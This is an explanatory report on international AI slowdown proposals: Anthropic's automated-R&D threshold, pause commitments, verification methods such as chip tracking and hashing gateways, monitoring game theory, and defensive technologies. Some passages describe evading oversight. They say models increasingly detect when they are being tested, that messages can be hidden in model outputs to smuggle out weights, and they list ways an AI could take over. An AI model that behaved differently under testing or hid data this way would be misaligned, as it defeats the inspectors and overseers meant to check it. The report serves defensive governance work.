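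Whether models had crossed the threshold soon became a practical question. In August, Anthropic reported that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

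On 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A trigger based on forecasts can go off early, which is useful because the company admits that it has previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. However, outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, and Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing some of the relevant forecasts.

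Now that the threshold has been met, the current policy requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, examine its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish reports that outsiders review, but it does not require a pause. These precautions are useful, but a reader who remembered the 2023 promise might have expected Anthropic to stop the work at such a threshold until the safeguards were ready.

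### Binding every developer to the same trigger

A danger-triggered promise is easier to keep if it binds the competitors too. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause if a model fails, and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. It describes four versions:

1. Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
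2. Participating developers agree together to pause under certain conditions.
3. One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The voluntary version has the same weakness as Anthropic's old policy. Under a collective agreement, reporting a failed test would no longer put a company at a disadvantage, so it would have less reason to explain the result away. Using one auditor would also stop each company from applying its own definition of danger. But a single careless developer could halt all the others, and companies that foresee this will press for lenient tests.

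Even willing companies may need a government's help to make such an agreement. Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging. A legal requirement would avoid that difficulty and also bind companies that refuse to sign, though only where that government's laws apply.

### A pause only if China pauses

In September 2026, Amodei sorted his proposals by who else has to act. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, whatever its competitors did. Limits on the pace of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the last step would need coordination with authoritarian governments. He considers the evaluators essential for checking any later promise about pace, so this unconditional step makes the conditional ones more credible.

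In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describing stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that if the company ever came to believe otherwise, it would stop. This is also a danger-triggered promise, but its trigger is the company's own opinion.

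International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that on 6 December he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause unilaterally, but that if there were a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, "then yes, we should do it". He thought such a pause was very unlikely, and especially unlikely to last, but wrote that "we should try".

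The two statements are more compatible than they look. A pause that includes China removes the fear that an authoritarian state will develop advanced AI first. His other two reasons still apply, so he presumably thinks they matter less than safety if everyone pauses.

If China is unlikely to agree, the United States has a good reason not to stop first but a much weaker reason not to make the offer, as with the two developers earlier.

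The statement is a weak commitment, though. Amodei cannot speak for the US government, and he did not say which countries "truly global" covers or what would count as verifiable. Someone who never expects to have to pause can accept such a condition without giving anything up. The best sign that a company means it would be spending on work that could help meet the condition, and the embedded evaluators are at least a start.

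He thinks a partial slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies, while export controls on chips and tighter security at AI labs would hold China back enough for them to do so without falling behind. China might also slow down somewhat for domestic political reasons, and the two governments might negotiate limited restraints. Much of this plan would work without a promise from China, but it depends on the democracies keeping their lead.

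Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei recommends that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Acting alone, Anthropic will wait 14 days and may lengthen this over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The difference gives some idea of what is lost by waiting for others. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These steps are small, but they are under way, and a competitor can match them without a treaty.

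### A pledge for researchers

Researchers could make conditional commitments even if their employers do not. The May 2026 LessWrong post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed something close to an assurance contract. Each researcher would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough colleagues across the leading companies made the same pledge. The proposal draws partly on the example of synthetic biologists who agreed to halt work on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

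The plan begins with a survey of what terms researchers would accept. If the answers were encouraging, a website would collect pledges and publish the number from each company under a disguised name. When the total reached the threshold, signatories might take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. The suggested companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

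Such a pledge could work without any chief executive's consent. It also addresses a reasonable fear, since a researcher who quits alone changes little and may lose their career. But the threshold does not remove the personal risk. Employers could dismiss people who walked out, and those on US H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face consequences beyond losing their jobs.

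Keeping signatures secret makes signing safer, but it also makes defection easier because nobody can tell which signatories kept working when the pledge took effect. The organisers would also have to confirm that signatories work at the companies, and the author knows of no risk-free way to check a work email address. People could reasonably withdraw if their circumstances changed, but many might find a reason to do so as the total approached the threshold.

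The author argues that the project would help even if it failed. Many pledges would show the public that researchers are willing to make a personal sacrifice, which is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on an open letter. That seems right. The author's other argument, that a failed pledge would strengthen the case for regulation by showing that the industry will not restrain itself, is less convincing because opponents could just as easily cite a low count as proof that researchers are not very worried.

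A walkout may also be becoming less effective. One commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, and estimated that the companies least likely to join were only two to five months behind. A year-long pause would therefore require their staff to walk out too. The author replied that the companies still need their researchers but agreed that a walkout may not stay effective. A strike will slow research less as AI does more of it, and METR has since found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, as The Straits Times reported.

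### Players who do not believe in the danger

All these promises assume that the parties fear the same disaster. Carlsmith warns that someone who thinks the risk is imaginary may rush ahead no matter what others do, and may not want an agreement that slows everyone down. He is partly right, but such a person may still accept a deal.

Suppose a government thinks the chance of extinction is zero in every case, and values a shared order at 0.8 and its rival's order at 0.3. Racing alone is worth 1 to it, waiting together is worth 0.8, and an even race is worth 0.65. It is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and it prefers a joint slowdown to a race only because it might lose. It would reject any agreement only if it thought its chance of winning was above about 71%.

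So a sceptical government that fears losing can have good reason to sign, but it will be a less reliable partner than one that fears extinction. The less a party believes in the danger, the more the agreement has to depend on verification. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, country A gained 0.05 by cheating undetected, while the sceptic gains 0.2. To deter the sceptic, the other side would need about a 57% chance of catching a secret advance in time to make the race even, compared with 26% for A.

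## Verification schemes

A government can sign an agreement with a rival it distrusts if it expects to discover cheating while there is still time to respond. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a 26% chance of catching a secret advance in time was enough to make a country keep its promise. By providing that chance, verification can make an agreement possible between countries that would not rely on each other's promises alone.

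*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that developers made their declared AI models as they claim, that those models comply with the rules, that no undeclared work takes place in known data centres, and that nobody is running hidden ones. Even an honest audit of one data centre is of little use if the forbidden training happens in another.

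### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes following each AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. This looks practical because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

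Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has matched just 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

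Satellites can find some of the others by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. The table gives sizes in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size (H100 equivalents) | Power | What an observer sees from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building |
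| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better than this single piece of open research. They also warn that an owner who tries to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

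MIRI's draft treaty would require inspection of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, but satellites reliably find only sites with about 10,000 or more. At the speeds MIRI assumes, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. Enforcing the 16-H100 threshold would therefore depend on sales records and informants, but small sites leave fewer records and employ fewer people who might talk.

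Inspectors also need to know that registered chips have not moved. They can visit in person or direct a live video tour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a less intrusive method, in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

### Auditing training runs

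Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. A developer could declare each training run and keep records of its code, data and intermediate results. Inspectors would pick parts of the run at random, repeat them on a computer they trust and compare the results with the records. They could also measure the data centre's power use to check that the declared work accounts for all its computing.

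Random checks can be very effective. If a fraction p of the records is false, k checks have a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of finding at least one false record. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however large the data centre is.

Rerunning the work raises an obvious problem, since the developer does not want a rival's inspectors to see its code or its customers' conversations. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device to deal with this. It sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and works in three steps:

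1. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the original data. The inspectors receive only the hashes.
2. The owner stores the original data.
3. If the inspectors later challenge a hash, the owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the hash and reruns the computation without showing anyone the contents.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so the owner can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that the owner has not altered the hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

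The design can still leak data, because an owner could hide messages in the small random variations in an AI model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the answers exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage, and developers have recently made good progress on it. The device makes it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, but it cannot stop the work itself, and guards still have to ensure that there is no other way out.

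A cruder approach is to restrict the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, judges that with one year of preparation, governments could securely remove the fast connections or limit their capacity. This approach suits a complete halt, in which the remaining chips only run existing models. It would be much less useful under Plan A, which allows companies to keep training.

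Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often replace technical verification methods that do not exist yet. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the same argument for inspecting whole companies. Inspectors would work alongside staff, question them, and use AI to search company files for possible violations.

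### Checking research

Governments would find it harder to enforce MIRI's proposed ban on some kinds of AI research than its limits on training, because research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how to verify a ban on frontier AI research. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with fewer than eight H100 equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. MIRI's draft treaty would require clusters to be declared only from 16 H100 equivalents, so much forbidden research could take place on chips that nobody has to report.

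The problem is more manageable because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project eventually needs more chips and becomes easier to notice. It also helps that most people obey the law. Scher informally estimates that a credible ban would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

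Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. A few are ways to prevent violations rather than detect them.

**Covert projects (8 mechanisms).** Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most effective ways to find a secret project. Governments could offer informants money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crime 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Other possibilities are interviews, international search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

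**Declared organisations (12).** Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving existing models but would have to accept monitoring. Resident auditors could watch their work, as US inspectors do at nuclear power plants, and AI systems could screen their code for forbidden research without showing it to a person. Several employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that no such research is happening. These statements would be easy to collect but of little use against a competent cheat.

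**Declared chips (5).** Inspectors could review the code of every large training run for new methods. This is one of Scher's most useful suggestions, because a secret team with a small cluster would want to borrow a large one to apply what it had learned. Inspectors could also check users' requests to AI models for forbidden research.

**Non-proliferation (3).** Governments could try to prevent companies from building AI that can do AI research, stop such systems from spreading, and keep today's best training methods secret.

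Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Checks on declared chips don't cover them, and a project could use them to run both experiments and AI researchers. At present, such a project also needs rare human experts, who may reveal it. Once AI can do the research, the project will need only chips and a capable model. That stage may be close, since Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold for automated research.

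Several other methods also have gaps. People may be able to disguise forbidden work from the AI that screens it. Nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do, so inspectors cannot be sure that an approved model is incapable of research. Testing models for unexplained improvements would provide a warning, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher also warns that governments could use the same monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

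### Keys to each other's data centres

Inspection lets a government detect a rival's cheating but does not stop it. Finke describes a more favourable arrangement in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how hardware for this might work. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls what the chip may do. If that processor required current licences from both governments, either government could stop the chip by refusing to renew its licence.

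Both countries would worry about who made the lock. They could design it together and justify every choice, which would make a hidden flaw harder to introduce. Or each could supply its own processor, and the device would shut down if the two disagreed. Each country could also build the locks for the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie think this might work for the enclosure but not for the processor, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing system could let one country restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

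They also suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had sabotaged a thousand devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but if they had sabotaged only a hundred, the chance would be about 10%. That may be good enough against secret training, which takes many chips, but stealing a powerful model might require only one compromised device.

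Shared keys would let a government respond to cheating without restarting its own dangerous development. They would also let it paralyse a rival's economy during an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action to prevent this abuse, but a cheat's ally could then block a justified halt. The keys would not work on hidden chips that have no locks.

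Finke hopes countries will build this infrastructure, but he assumes in his proposal that they have not. Without it, he thinks the main deterrent to a great power breaking the agreement would be the damage to its reputation.

### What is ready

| Method | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering | In use in other fields | Depends on the loyalty and skill of the cheats |
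| On-site inspection | In use in other fields | Intrusive |
| Satellite searches | Work for sites above about 10 MW | Miss small or hidden sites |
| Security features inside AI chips | Some versions on sale | Not secure enough against a hostile state |
| Location checks by signal delay | New | Cover only registered chips |
| Limits on connections between chips | Possible with a year's preparation | Also prevent permitted training |
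| Cankaya's gateway device | Design and software simulation | No hardware yet, and some leaks |
| Automatic checks on what chips are doing | Under research | Developers may disguise the work |
| Shared keys | Proposed | Require new or modified hardware |

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, each able to provide meaningful evidence by itself. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The three technical layers are security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

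### How much time inspectors have

Finding a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. Gan models how that time changes during a pause by two countries, one of which is six months behind the other.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. Suppose the follower's own research advances at a constant speed a, the gap is G, and diffusion closes a share δ of it each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

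T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and computing power grows. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's assumption that the follower then needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, twice its original lag. For this to hold, diffusion has to account for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

The leader therefore begins the pause with a response window of 12 months. If the follower resumes development in secret, the leader has to find out and restart within that time. But in the model, both countries keep adding chips and double their computing power every six months, so a secret advance that begins later goes faster. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the gap between the two countries' AI systems has not changed.

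A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. To see when the cost becomes too high, Gan gives each country four payoffs:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

Let m be the rate at which monitoring uncovers a secret advance, in findings per month. Over a window of w months, the chance of catching a cheat is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught ends up in a race. Cheating therefore does not pay if

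m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w,

where 2.2 is what successful cheating is worth above a race, and 1.5 is what cooperation is worth above a race. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

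| Version of the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation supportable through |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Gan applies a simulated 32% reduction in risk, which lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. With monitoring at half the cost, the calculation stops at month 31.8 because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start because the required 13.79 months is longer than the initial window.

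Deterrence in this model takes surprisingly little monitoring. At the start, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance within 12 months is enough to deter cheating. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and even the most monitoring that the countries would pay for leaves a 51% chance of success. To rely on deterrence, anyone with a strict risk limit would have to be very confident that both governments respond to incentives as the model assumes.

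### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and the dates depend heavily on the assumptions. The game assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. The simulation of AI development gives a risk of 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause and 80% for a race. With those risks, cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower knows this. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, cooperation is worth less and lasts only until month 0.1.

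The baseline also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrinks as well, and 12 months of secret progress is enough for the leader to win, cooperation ends at month 12.4. Rivals that are more alike have even less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months, so at the baseline monitoring cost an agreement cannot begin.

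Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first. The assumption makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack. The game leaves out false alarms and renegotiation. Even when cooperation can be sustained, both countries may end up racing.

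The shrinking window is more believable than any of the dates, because it follows directly from the growth in computing power. It is a serious problem for Plan A, whose pause lasts five years. Limiting chip production during the pause would be one remedy, since in this model the window stops shrinking if computing power stops growing. Tracking chips would also help. Gan assumes a cheat secretly runs its entire normal programme, but a project confined to a small stock of hidden chips would take much longer to catch up.

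### Domestic rules while a rival races

Without an agreement, some rules that make one country's AI development safer can make the world less safe. Gan tests two such rules. A monthly risk ceiling slows development enough to keep the current danger below a set level. A research lag makes companies use an older model to help build the next one, much like the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei recommends.

The ceiling lowers the risk that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. But when the follower keeps racing, the global risk rises from 80% to 97% with the ceiling and to 87% with the lag. Both rules slow the leader most in the late, dangerous stage of development, which gives the follower time to reach that stage too. Spreading the delay more evenly works better. If the leader devotes 5% of its computing power to capability research and 25% to safety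 throughout, the global risk falls to 41%.

This result depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If both countries continue to the end regardless, the risk is 99% in a race, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the lag. The assumption also matters for agreements, since a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7% risk if the first to finish ends the danger, but 79% if it does not.

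### When inspection is a threat

In Gan's game, the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Gan summarises this argument but leaves it out of the game. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how to sabotage it, how the company trains its models, or what the armed forces use them for. A country that has to reveal that much to prove compliance may prefer no agreement.

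Even a small loss of security from admitting inspectors might end cooperation early. In Gan's example, the benefit of cooperating over racing, after monitoring costs, is 0.64 for each country at the start, 0.30 after a year and only 0.04 after 18 months. If admitting inspectors also did damage worth 0.3 to a country's security, cooperation would end after about a year instead of at month 18.9.

One reply is to design checks that reveal less. Cankaya's device gives inspectors only hashes, and Baker and colleagues would restrict verification to large-scale computing and use technology that keeps models, data and code confidential. These measures address worries about stolen secrets much better than worries about sabotage, since guards and inspectors would still have to visit the buildings.

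Plan A relies on openness instead. If companies have already published their training methods, inspectors have few secrets to steal, but the leading country loses part of its lead.

One can also accept the exposure and argue that a race is worse. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that the United States slow its own development and offer China a mutual audit. China would have strong reasons to agree, because inspections would assure it that American AI was not being used recklessly and would reduce the risk of military escalation. That seems plausible if both governments fear advanced AI more than each other's spies, but some officials on each side will fear the spies more.

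The objection that verification would expose secrets is most serious for an agreement signed soon, because resident inspectors and interviews are available now but reveal a lot, while the methods that would protect secrets still need development. A country could reduce this problem by starting that development before negotiations begin. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes testing location checks and similar tools on exported chips, where they would already help enforce trade controls. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration of their device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

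## Defensive technologies and safer kinds of AI

Even a slowdown that rivals can check needs their agreement, but other measures can be taken alone. A software company can repair its own code, a city can filter the air in its schools, and an AI developer can leave instructions for cyberattacks out of its training data. These are the easiest options to create, and several already exist. It is less clear how much risk they remove, since a measure that stops a terrorist from misusing AI may do nothing about an AI system that escapes human control.

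### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that people should delay dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. It appeals to those who doubt that anyone can stop a profitable technology for good, because it only requires changing which technologies arrive first.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford name three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Defensive technologies, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus, limit the harm another technology can do. Safety technologies make the dangerous technology itself safer, which is the aim of alignment research. Substitutes, such as solar panels in place of coal, do the same job at lower risk.

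A simple calculation shows why timing matters. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year D and full protection against it in year P. If catastrophe strikes at a constant rate h per year in between, the total risk is

1 − e^(−h(P − D)).

In an invented example, the danger arrives in year 3, protection arrives in year 8, and the rate is 4% a year, which gives a risk of 18%. Bringing the protection forward by two years lowers the risk to 11%, and also delaying the danger by two years lowers it to 4%. Each step shortens the exposure by two years, but a single actor can often only bring the protection forward. The formula fits a danger that might strike in any year, such as engineered pandemics, but it fits badly if the first uncontrollable AI system causes the catastrophe soon after it arrives.

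Someone also has to be able to predict what a technology will do and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and that the principle can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread. A later version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), mentions halting dangerous technologies as well as delaying them.

### Defensive acceleration

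Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, built a programme on the same idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants to speed up work on technologies that make defence easier than attack, as long as the defence does not depend on a powerful central authority. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and helped it leave a lot of power with its provinces.

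Buterin separates the world of atoms from the world of bits. He divides the former by scale and the latter by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he matches three of the resulting domains to ways an AI might take over the world.

| Domain | What defines it | Examples of defences | Matching AI attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Atoms, large scale | Satellite internet, local supplies of essentials | None listed |
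| Biological | Atoms, small scale | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, fast vaccines | Creating a plague |
| Cyber | Bits, clear attacker | Secure phone chips, hardened operating systems | Hacking computers |
| Information | Bits, disputed attacker | Crowd-sourced fact checks, prediction markets | Persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other |

He admits that the sorting is imperfect, because some technologies help both sides and some change roles over time. The requirement to decentralise is more distinctive, and it addresses Carlsmith's worry about concentrated power, because a technology such as an air filter can protect people without requiring them to trust its owner.

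The criticism that Buterin found most convincing came from AI safety researchers, who argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow the development of dangerous AI. In 2025 he accepted much of this and suggested two remedies. One is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over during an attack, which would push owners to secure it. A single government could pass such a law. The other is hardware that could cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, which would need broad agreement. He considers both stopgaps because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, by which time the defences would have to be ready.

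### Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

Attackers break into computers through flaws in software, and AI has become very good at finding them. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models found under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Defenders who use such models first can repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

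The use of AI to secure Mozilla's Firefox browser is encouraging. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then helped Mozilla find and fix 271 flaws in a single version of the browser. That work was part of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to the model so they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model.

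Anthropic also searches for flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Claude lists possible flaws, then one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each one and judges how serious it is. The maintainers receive a report on the flaws the firm confirms. Some flaws go to the maintainers without this check. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November 2026.

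| What happened | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| The maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

About one report in eight had led to a fix, because the people reviewing flaws at outside firms cannot keep up with the rate at which Claude finds them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code do much better. Business customers used another Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

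The security company VulnCheck is much less impressed, counting only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 findings are labelled "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never replied to the report. He adds that the 94% confirmation rate covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed. The rate counts a flaw as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers do not plan to fix it.

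VulnCheck's most damaging example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to be judged. One project proves little about others, but volunteers had to spend time on every false alarm.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or the fixes may have come in time. The count measures repairs, so it doesn't show how many attacks they prevented.

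### Stopping engineered pathogens

AI could help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person would still have to make it, and it would still have to spread. Defenders can work to prevent both.

Buterin concentrates on the spread. He wants sensors to detect a new disease automatically and people everywhere to have a vaccine or another protective treatment within a month. Until then, clean indoor air would slow the disease without anyone having to change their behaviour. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so several partial defences can be enough together. Suppose that each case would normally cause three more, and that air filters prevent 40% of transmission. Each case then causes 1.8 more. If 60% of people also wear masks or stay at home when they test positive, and this prevents 80% of the transmission from them, the number falls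 to

1.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.94,

and the outbreak dies out. The 60% comes from a pandemic that Buterin imagines in 2042, and the other figures are invented. His pipeline from detection to vaccine in a month is still a goal, though air filters and wastewater monitoring are already in use.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences to stop someone from making a pathogen. Wittmann and colleagues tested this screening software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. They used freely available AI design tools to rewrite 72 harmful proteins as more than 70,000 variants that had different sequences but might still do the same damage. The screening programs could not reliably detect the variants. The team told the developers, who updated their software before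 the results became public. The updated programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

This is a good result for a defence that a few software developers improved without a treaty. But the researchers worked entirely on computers, so the 97% refers to predicted danger, and the remaining 3% could matter. If each variant had an independent 3% chance of passing, someone who ordered 25 of them would have about an even chance of getting one through. The rejected orders should attract attention, but only if suppliers share information about them. A supplier that doesn't screen its orders provides no protection.

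### AI as researcher, forecaster and mediator

A developer can also use AI to work on the problems that make AI dangerous. Carlsmith supports this partly because there are too few human alignment researchers and they work too slowly. A company can start without anyone's permission and publish the results so that less careful competitors benefit too. But much of what makes an AI system a good safety researcher also makes it good at building stronger AI, so a company has to keep deciding which of the two gets its computing power.

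Better forecasts would help governments notice danger in time. Buterin recommends prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices indicate how likely those events are. He has also designed a way to extend human judgement with AI. Competing AI models answer a set of questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. A human jury answers a small random sample of the same questions, and the models that agree best with the jury get the most weight. He designed this to distribute money among open-source projects, but a funder could use it to compare proposals for AI safety research.

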